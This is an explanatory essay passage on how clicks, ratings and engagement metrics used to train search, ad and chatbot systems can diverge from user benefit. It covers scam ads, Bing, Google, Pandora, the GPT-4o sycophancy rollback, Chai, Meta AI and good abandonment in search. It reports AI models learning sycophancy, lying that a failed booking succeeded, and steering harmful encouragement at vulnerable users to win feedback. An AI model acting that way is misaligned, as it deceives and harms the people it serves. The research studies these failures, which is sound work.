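Several groups have since tried to make scam ads more expensive for Meta by suing it. Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads* lists suits by the Consumer Federation of America in April 2026 and by Santa Clara County, California, in May. In September, three users who said scammers had cheated them sued Meta over ads for fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026).

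On 22 October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads* reports that the state wants civil penalties, compensation for consumers and the profits Meta allegedly made unlawfully. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. The complaint relies partly on the Reuters reporting, so its 10 per cent figure does not independently confirm the original figure.

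The outcome may depend largely on whether the court sees Meta as a host for other people's ads or as a participant in them. The complaint alleges that Meta "knowingly helped create and optimize these ads", according to Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*. Michael Yelnosky, a law professor quoted in the article, says the alleged conduct would take Meta out of the role of "passive poster", but that the state still has to support its allegations with facts.

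Meta's earlier comparison of fines and revenue may no longer hold. Mint reports that the day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about the privacy of their data. That is 25 times the fines that Meta's document had anticipated for scam ads, though the New Mexico case was not about such ads.

### The Bing fault that raised revenue

A platform can also profit from a worse product by accident. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, so Bing earned roughly 18 per cent more from each query.

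People searched again because they had not found what they wanted. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked better beside the poor results. The fault therefore greatly improved query share and revenue per search, two of the main goals set by Bing's executives. Kohavi and colleagues compare the gain to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

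To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If poor results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. But if people later get frustrated and come back only eight times a month, it falls to 17,600. A short test would detect the rise in queries per session but could easily miss the later drop in sessions.

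The first term, users per month, can't serve as a measure in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people are in each group. Bing therefore chose sessions per user as the key measure to increase, on the assumption that satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should fall, as long as people still complete their tasks, because people also make fewer queries when they give up.

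Like any measure based on return visits, sessions per user can be inflated by people who come back out of habit. Kohavi and colleagues also do not say whether sessions fell during the faulty test. Still, judging tests by sessions per user makes it much harder for a team to win by making search results worse.

Bing kept trying to earn more from ads. Bing (2013) describes a test in which adding extra links to ads raised revenue but worsened measures of user engagement, probably because the ads took up more of the page. Bing then reduced the average number of ads per query, and the new feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with no measurable harm to users. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on online experiments, explains that both revenue and engagement should be checked because a team judged on revenue alone could plaster the site with ads.

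### How Google measured learned ad blindness

Google studied how people who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this "ads blindness". They call the opposite effect, in which good experiences make people more willing to click, "ads sightedness".

A long test alone can't measure how users learn to respond to ads. Suppose that for three months one group sees the usual ads and another sees more ads of lower quality. The second group's click rate differs partly because its ads are different and partly because its members have learned to respond differently. The direct effect of the ads is usually much larger than the effect of learning, and it shifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system, so it can easily hide the learning.

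Google solved this by adding a period at the end of the test when both groups saw the same ads. In an invented example, if the first group then clicked on 2.00 per cent of ads and the second on 1.90 per cent, the second group's rate would be 5 per cent lower, and the groups' earlier experience must account for the difference. A similar period before the test checked that the groups had started out alike.

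This method gives no answer until the test is over. To follow the learning as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues added a third group, whose members changed every day. Google identified users by their cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser. Each day it drew new cookies from a large pool that normally saw the usual ads, and gave them the changed ads for that day only. The learned effect on day t is then

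click rate of people who have seen the changed ads for t days / click rate of people seeing them for one day − 1

Both groups see the same kind of ads on that day, so seasons and system updates affect them equally. Only their past experience differs.

The researchers followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, along a curve of roughly this form:

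effect(t) = final effect × (1 − e^(−αt))

The same learning rate α fitted all ten reasonably well. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found in *Focusing on the Long-term* that people became more or less willing to click depending on the relevance of the ads they had seen and the quality of the pages those ads linked to.

People delete cookies and use several devices, so the groups studied may not represent all users. Each study took about three months, which left Hohnhold and colleagues with few examples to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short tests. The model also did not work for changes to the page design. They did check for false effects, and ad quality would be unlikely to predict the results so reliably if the results came only from a bias in the cookies.

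### Showing fewer ads

Google acted on the findings in 2011 by changing the auction's ranking formula to include an ad's long-term effect on users, which put more emphasis on whether people were satisfied after clicking. Over two years, it also cut the number of ads on mobile searches by about half. This reduced revenue substantially at first, but Hohnhold and colleagues report that it was good for both users and the business.

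Revenue can recover after such a large cut because the least valuable ads are cut first. If they bring in 4 per cent of revenue, clicks on the remaining ads need to rise by only about 4.2 per cent to replace it, since 0.96 × 1.042 is about 1. A week-long test would record most of the loss and little of the recovery.

An experiment at the music service Pandora also found that short tests underestimate how much ads reduce listening. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) reports that Pandora kept listeners in groups that heard different numbers of ads for 21 months. People who heard more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were more likely to have stopped listening by the final month. The effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

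Some companies now vary the number of ads they show depending on the situation. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) tested such a system on 22.3 million users and found that it gave a better trade-off between revenue and purchases than fixed numbers of ads did.

### When long-term revenue protects users

Google's results show that a company that cares only about revenue can serve its users better and still make as much money. This requires users to notice poor ads and change their behaviour, and the company to measure that change over months. A single advertiser has little reason to avoid misleading ads, because the wariness they cause is spread across everyone's ads. The platform loses clicks across all its advertisers, so it has more reason to prevent misleading ads.

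Even then, revenue is only loosely linked to user benefit. Google's main outcome was still a click, and people may click on more ads without being better off. At Pandora, more ads also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription, so a company can earn money by annoying its users. Facebook has withheld ads from a small group of users for years, and Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, reports no significant difference between how much they and users who see ads value the service. That suggests that ads do little harm to the average user, but also that users may not punish the company for showing them.

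An average can also hide a few people's large losses. In the example of the two investment ads, the scam earns the platform an extra $25 per 1,000 impressions and produces 0.3 victims, or about $83 per victim. Even if every victim left for good, the platform would lose money only if they would otherwise have brought in more than $83 each. If only one in four left, the threshold would be about $333 each. Most of the other people who clicked would lose only a little time, and their reactions would largely determine how much ad blindness the platform measured. Long-term experiments can therefore give a company good reason to remove ads that disappoint many people, but much less reason to remove a scam that causes a few people severe losses.

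## ChatGPT: user ratings and usage as training and launch signals

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it launched the update largely because people in a trial seemed to like it.

Ratings are limited evidence, though they look like better evidence than clicks because the person has seen the answer and chosen to judge it. They are rare, come from the few people who bother to give them, much like YouTube's survey answers, and come early. Someone who asks whether to leave a job and open a café can tap thumbs-up the same evening, but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good.

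### From a thumbs-up to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chat models. Engineers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals, each with its own weight, cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

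Nobody has rated a new answer yet, so engineers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react to it. The reward model learns from logged conversations much as a click model does, with a thumbs-up labeled 1 and a thumbs-down labeled 0.

In its simplest form, the combined reward is

reward = primary reward + k · predicted user feedback

where k is the weight on feedback. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a flattering answer or a candid one.

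| | Primary reward | User feedback | Total at k = 0.4 | Total at k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The flattering answer wins when k exceeds 0.5, because 0.6 + 0.9k is then greater than 0.8 + 0.5k. It can also win without any increase in k. If other changes to the training cut the influence of the primary reward by 30 per cent, the flattering answer wins at k = 0.4, by 0.78 to 0.76.

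Flattery becomes more common well before it wins. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, so training changes the odds of each answer instead of always selecting the best one. With the standard penalty, the ideal result is

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) · exp(reward / β)

where P₀ is the probability before training and a larger β means a stronger penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the model flatters 12 per cent of the time at k = 0, 40 per cent at k = 0.4 and 60 per cent at k = 0.6. A weight at which the candid answer still scores higher has more than tripled the amount of flattery.

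### The update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, combined several adjustments, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One was the additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before launch, the new model generally did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. The only warning in OpenAI's account came from its expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off.

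OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check on this update because, like Kuaishou's test of its satisfaction survey, it measured the same kind of ratings the model had been trained to increase.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI saw clearly that the model was not behaving as expected. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later wrote that the updated model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

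OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The post does not describe any test that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs data is a plausible but unproven contributor.

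OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, invite some users to try models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

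### What reporters added

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about the period. According to Slashdot's summary of its account, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from the same investigation that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success, and that a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often.

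These reports broadly agree with OpenAI's post but differ on whether the company had detected the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it, which suggests that the company lacked a way to detect the problem. The Decoder reports that the tone team had warned that HH was too sycophantic, which suggests that the company knew of the problem but trusted the usage figures more. Both accounts could be true if the team gave its warning outside the formal tests.

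The update also can't explain everything that went wrong with GPT-4o. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Going back to an earlier version might not have solved that problem.

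### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Other companies had rewarded usage directly. Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the app's logs to predict whether a user would continue the conversation after an answer. For each reply, the chatbot wrote four answers and sent the one with the highest score. Refined versions of this method lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent.

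A 30-day test compared three things the reward model could predict. Retention is the share of new users still using the app on day 30.

| Prediction used as the reward | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. People may send another message because they are enjoying themselves or because they have to correct the chatbot. Asking for a different answer is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction. Irvine and colleagues treat engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot, so they didn't test whether the people who stayed were less lonely or just more attached to the app.

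Chai's star ratings also show why ratings are hard to learn from. Users gave the maximum of four stars 84.3 per cent of the time and one star 1.6 per cent. Training the reward model to predict whether an answer would get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, while training it to predict whether an answer would get at least two increased length by 8.7 per cent. Ratings may therefore be more useful for avoiding bad answers than for choosing among good ones. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

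### Models that learn whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a more extreme possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, several months before the GPT-4o update. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models.

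In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give poor feedback when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. The rating came too early to penalize this, since a real customer would find out only later that the booking had failed. In other settings, the chatbot learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage drug use when users wanted approval for it.

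Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will grade it. A chatbot can get a lot of information about a user from their conversation, and more if it has access to earlier ones.

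Average scores can easily miss such behaviour. In 1,000 conversations, 2 per cent is only 20, and standard test prompts may include none like those users' messages. The models trained with a user population that was 2 per cent exploitable scored about the same on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before training.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly. The chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and discouraged the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

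The researchers chose settings where manipulation would get better feedback, and simulated users may reward behavior that real people would not. The experiment is good evidence that training on feedback can produce targeted harm, but it can't show how often this happens in commercial products.

### Hearts on Meta AI

Meta has tested a reward based on users' reactions. Users of its Meta AI assistant can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which they do for about one in 1,000 messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million logged answers to predict hearts. They raised the share of answers with hearts in this data to 10 per cent to give the model enough examples.

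They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on this reward. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
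| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training for hearts therefore taught the model to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting. Per million answers, the strongest weight produced about 280 more hearts and about 20,800 more answers with a farewell.

The reward for hearts led the assistant to ask about half as many follow-up questions. This is almost the opposite of the effect of Chai's reward for continued conversation, which favours answers that keep people talking. Neither reward depends on whether the person got what they needed.

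Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They acknowledge that hearts are only a proxy for satisfaction. Their reward model predicted the heart rates of ten earlier versions of the assistant well, with a correlation of 0.95, but it distinguished factual answers from false ones poorly. It also sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. The lower weight had milder side effects, but its gain in hearts was uncertain, plausibly anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 19 per cent.

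### Engagement as the stated goal

The explicit goal of Meta's user-made AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, is engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them, eight of which Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025. Seven of those eight increased engagement in week-long tests.

Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers and chose the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues found users' logged reactions too noisy to be the main signal. They predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help choose examples for an earlier stage of training.

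Even so, the twelfth version failed. Meta's reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7 per cent of user prompts, an unusually high win rate. Yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent, and the share of people using the characters barely changed. The model had learned to get higher scores from the reward model without appealing more to users. Meta now treats any win rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign.

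Engagement per active user has a weakness like the click-through rate's. Suppose 100 people chat for ten minutes each and another 100 for two minutes, for an average of six. If half of the second group leave, the average rises to 7.3 minutes even though total use falls. Meta guards against this by also measuring how many people use the characters. It also checked the models for safety and for how well they followed a character's instructions, but none of these measures shows whether people benefited from the conversations.

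### Citations that nobody checks

Users also reward signs of reliability without checking them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks through a public website where people typed a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and voted for the one they preferred.

People tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. To find out whether the citations had to be relevant, the researchers used a language model to check about 800 conversations, comparing each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. They then estimated how much each kind of citation was associated with winning votes, using the formula

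P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βx))

Here x is the difference between the two answers in the number of such citations, on a standardised scale, and β is the strength of the association. β was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise equal and x is 1, the first would win 57.1 per cent of the time with extra supporting citations and 56.8 per cent with extra irrelevant ones.

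The simplest explanation is that most people see the links but don't open them before voting. But the result is only a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that people liked. Miroyan and colleagues also don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Still, training on such votes would reward a model almost as much for adding an irrelevant link as for adding a useful one. A company could reduce the problem by checking citations separately and giving no credit for those that don't support the claim.

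### User signals after the rollback

OpenAI continued to value user preferences after April 2025. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been showing ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day and using their choices to train GPT-4o. According to a passage ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, staff called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, which suggests that much of what users preferred had little to do with ability.

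In the same month, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" over competition and asked for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Journal's reporting. Futurism took this as a push for engagement even if it meant more sycophancy. That worry is reasonable, but the effect would depend on how much weight OpenAI gave the signals and what it used to offset them.

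OpenAI had good commercial reasons to listen to users. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users. When OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025, the backlash was so strong that OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026, citing declining traffic, though the Journal reported that officials had also found its potential for harm difficult to contain. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm that the plaintiffs connect to ChatGPT. One user told the Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide, so its emotional appeal may have helped some people as well as harming others.

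Tests of later models suggest improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which draws on a Journal report of October 2026, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two thirds. Independent research offers some support. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

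OpenAI also reports that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model. Even at the higher rate, a conversation with 50 such responses would have about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one policy violation, if violations were independent.

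## Web searches that succeed without a click

Many searches that end without a click succeed because the results page already contains the answer. Search engines long treated these searches as failures, a mistake that matters more now that Google puts AI-written summaries above its links. Companies can partly separate the successes from the failures by tracking how people scroll and read, but that doesn't establish whether the answer was right.

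### Why a missing click looked like failure

When a results page was mostly a list of links, people usually had to open one to get what they wanted. Search companies used clicks to train their rankings and to compare versions of their engines. A person who neither clicked nor tried another query seemed to have given up. Engineers call this abandonment, and search companies worked to reduce it.

Results pages then began to include weather reports, share prices, telephone numbers and more useful snippets. Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate has no reason to click. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) named this outcome "good abandonment" in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. The person abandons the search without clicking or searching again because the results page has met their need.

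The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 searches from one week in autumn 2008, all with no click and no further query within 24 hours. They didn't know what the people had wanted, so they first read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the most likely need. The exchange rate search passed, but "free ringtones" failed because the person presumably wanted a download. The researchers counted doubtful cases as passes, so the rates in the table are upper limits.

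| Abandoned searches a results page could have answered | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

They then looked at the results page Google actually returned. It clearly or possibly met the user's need in 70 per cent of the mobile searches that had passed and 56 per cent of the PC ones. In one search where it didn't, the user wanted the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, which a results page could have shown.

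The needs varied by country and device. On American phones, 43 per cent of the searches that passed were for a local address or telephone number, 22 per cent for a short answer and 12 per cent for a share price. Weather made up 18 per cent on Chinese phones but less than 3 per cent in every other group. Celebrities were the largest category on Japanese PCs.

Local searches made up 26 per cent of the total on Chinese PCs but under 3 per cent on Chinese phones. Google's pages often answered them poorly, and Li and colleagues suspect that phone users had stopped trying. If so, a category can have few abandoned searches because people have stopped searching for it.

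The researchers also admit that their guesses could be wrong. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui" to find out which university the letters stood for. He found the answer on the results page and put his phone away. They would have classed that query as a search for the university's website, a kind of search that a results page can't satisfy.

### How a better page loses an A/B test

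Suppose a search engine tests a new page that answers simple questions above the links, and 1,000 people see each version.

| Per 1,000 searches | Links only | Answer above the links |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with a click | 600 | 250 |
| People helped after a click | 420 | 175 |
| People helped without a click | 50 | 500 |
| Total helped | 470 | 675 |

The new page helps 205 more people, but its click-through rate falls from 60 to 25 per cent. A team that judges the test by clicks will reject the new page. Counting only satisfied clicks would lead to the same decision, because those fall from 420 to 175.

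Ranking models trained on clicks can learn the same mistake. If one site's snippet gives the answer and another's only indicates that the page has it, the second site may get the click even though the first one helped the person.

### Detecting satisfaction from gestures

Counting every search without a click as a success would be just as wrong. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), a Microsoft study, asked people why they had abandoned searches, both in a survey afterwards and at the moment they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one case in five had nothing to do with satisfaction. An interruption, for example, can end a search whether or not the results were good.

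Four years later, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, tried to identify good abandonment from how people moved around the page on their phones. Their system recorded how often, how far and how fast people swiped, and which parts of the page were on the screen. It estimated how long someone spent reading an answer by dividing the time between the things in view according to their size:

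reading time = Σ (seconds in view) × (area of the answer on screen / area of the screen)

If an answer fills half the screen for six seconds and a quarter of it for another four, its estimated reading time is 3 + 1 = 4 seconds. Other query and session features included the number of words in the query and whether the person reworded it afterwards.

The labels came from two sources. In a user study, 60 people did five short tasks, such as finding a sports score, and rated their satisfaction from one to five. The researchers counted a four or five as satisfied. Because people rated whole tasks, the researchers credited a satisfied rating to the last query and marked the earlier ones as failures. For a larger sample, paid judges guessed whether people had been satisfied with real searches made through a digital assistant in June 2015. For each search, the judges saw a screenshot and the queries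 before and after it. The first two judges agreed 73 per cent of the time.

Total time on the page had no significant correlation with satisfaction in either set. More time viewing an answer tended to go with satisfaction, while more swiping and exposure to ordinary results tended to go with dissatisfaction. These differences are another reason to distrust a single dwell-time threshold.

| Accuracy on abandoned searches | User study | Judged searches |
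|---|---|---|
| Call every one a failure | 68% | 55% |
| Call it a success unless the person reworded the query | 61% | 53% |
| Query and session features | 73% | 64% |
| Gestures | 70% | 64% |
| Both | 75% | 68% |

The combined model classified 75 per cent of the searches correctly. Calling every search a failure would have been correct for 68 per cent of them, but would have found none of the successes. The combined model found 78 per cent of the successes and 74 per cent of the failures, though only 59 per cent of the searches it called successes were in fact successful.

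The user study probably also overstates how useful the session features are, because the researchers marked any query followed by another in the same task as a failure, and one of the features was whether the person reworded the query. Gesture features are less affected. The participants were mostly young computer scientists doing tasks chosen to have short answers, so the lower figure for real searches is a better guide.

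Williams and colleagues could have reached 78 per cent in the user study by also giving the model the types of answer on the page, but they chose not to rely on this information because the search engine controls it. If a weather box counted as evidence of satisfaction, a ranking system trained on the metric could learn to show weather boxes everywhere. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) did find that simple answers, such as the time in another city, satisfied people more than complex ones, such as news.

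### A live metric for search success

A detector of good abandonment is most useful to a search company if it can score experiments on live traffic. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) added a detector that used data on what was visible on the screen to an existing measure of search success. In an A/B test on millions of users, including good abandonment significantly changed the overall metric.

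On desktop computers, cursor movements can be used instead of swipes. Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2020), in *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements*, trained a neural network on the cursor's position over time, using 107 abandoned searches on Yahoo. Given one good and one bad abandonment, the network would rank the good one higher about 63 per cent of the time. A simpler model that used counts of movements and scrolls reached 61 per cent, and with so few searches the difference could easily be chance. The labels were also narrow, because a search counted as good only if the person had noticed a fact box and found it useful. A search answered by a snippet instead counted as bad.

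In Microsoft's latest and much larger study, *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges watched recordings of whole search sessions and labelled 6,904 queries as successful or not. Of the 1,895 abandoned queries, 53.2 per cent had succeeded, while 6.5 per cent of the queries with a click had failed. The sample deliberately over-represents difficult sessions, so these aren't the rates for all searches.

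The team trained a model on the labels, then used it to score live searches from clicks, scrolling, time on the page and reworded queries. A session's score is the average predicted success of its queries. On abandoned queries, the model's balanced accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the previous rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures correctly identified.

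Even a detector this rough can reverse the result of the A/B test above. Suppose it correctly identifies 68 per cent of the successes and 68 per cent of the failures among searches without a click, and that the team measures satisfied clicks perfectly. On the old page, it would count 34 of the 50 successes and 112 of the 350 failures as good abandonment. On the new page, it would count 340 of the 500 successes and 80 of the 250 failures. Adding the satisfied clicks gives 566 for the old page and 595 for the new one, so the new page correctly wins, but by 29 rather than its true lead of 205.

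This works only if the detector makes errors at the same rate on both pages. A large answer box may reduce scrolling whether or not it helps, and a model that treats little scrolling as a good sign would then overrate the box. Hwang and colleagues don't use the metric when a new design interferes with the data it needs, so it may be unavailable for some of the largest page changes.

In one real experiment, a new ranking model got more clicks but produced less predicted good abandonment, and the combined metric showed no significant gain. In another, a click measure fell while good abandonment rose. The teams investigated both changes instead of launching the first and rejecting the second. Across 12 experiments, the combined metric moved in the same direction as sessions per user seven times and in the opposite direction once, and the other four results were unclear. This is reasonable support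 for the metric, but people can return out of habit, and the judges inferred success from recordings without asking the searchers.

### AI summaries and clicks

In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which summarise web pages above the search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, used a month of browsing data from 900 American adults. When a search produced a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result 8 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it did not. They clicked on a source cited in the summary 1 per cent of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of results pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent of those without.

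Summaries appear more often for long queries and questions, which might get fewer clicks anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data, controlling for query type and each person's habits. The differences remained, and for short queries that weren't questions, the odds of a click were roughly half as high when a summary appeared. They make no causal claim. They also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

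A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen provides better evidence of cause. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that in this experiment, summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent and increased searches without a click by 33 per cent, but did not improve reported satisfaction. People may have been about as satisfied with the summaries as with the pages they would otherwise have opened. That would be a weaker benefit than in the invented A/B test, where the new page helped many more people.

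AI summaries also change what a click means. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that someone who reads a summary, then opens a result and stays for more than 30 seconds, may be there because the summary left something out or because it made them curious about a related topic. The old rule would count both visits as successes for the page, but only the second reflects well on the summary. The researchers collected ratings of summaries from about 5,400 users of a search engine and trained a language model to interpret each action in context before predicting the rating. The model predicted ratings better than the existing methods they tested.

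### Whether the summary was right

People who believe a summary leave the page in the same way whether it is right or wrong. If someone asks how long cooked rice keeps and the summary gives the wrong number of days, the log may contain a short read, little scrolling and no second query. A detector of good abandonment would probably count this as a success, and the person might give the summary five stars.

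*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's medical summaries, reports that people rarely check a summary against its sources, though they could catch more errors by opening them. The summary's accuracy therefore matters more than it would if people treated the summary as a starting point.

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed a summary for 13.7 per cent of all the queries and 64.7 per cent of those that were questions. The researchers split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages did not support 11 per cent of the claims. They conflicted with 4.1 per cent, and for the other 7 per cent the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the claim. If the claims came from all the summaries, each summary averaged about 13 claims, of which one or two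 lacked support.

The 11 per cent figure is not an error rate, because an unsupported claim can be true and a supported one can repeat an error from its source. But the audit gives Google information that no click rate could, because it doesn't rely on the reader's reaction. Google says it shows summaries only when it is highly confident in their quality (the next section covers systems that decline to answer).

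### When a better ranking produces less feedback

Even an accurate ranking can leave a search engine short of evidence. Ma, who trained rankings on how far people looked down Baidu's pages, models a rational searcher who weighs the effort of each further look against the chance of finding something better. In simplified form, the person looks at the next result only if

E[max(x − M, 0)] > c

where x is the unknown value of the next result, M is the value of the best one so far and c is the effort of looking.

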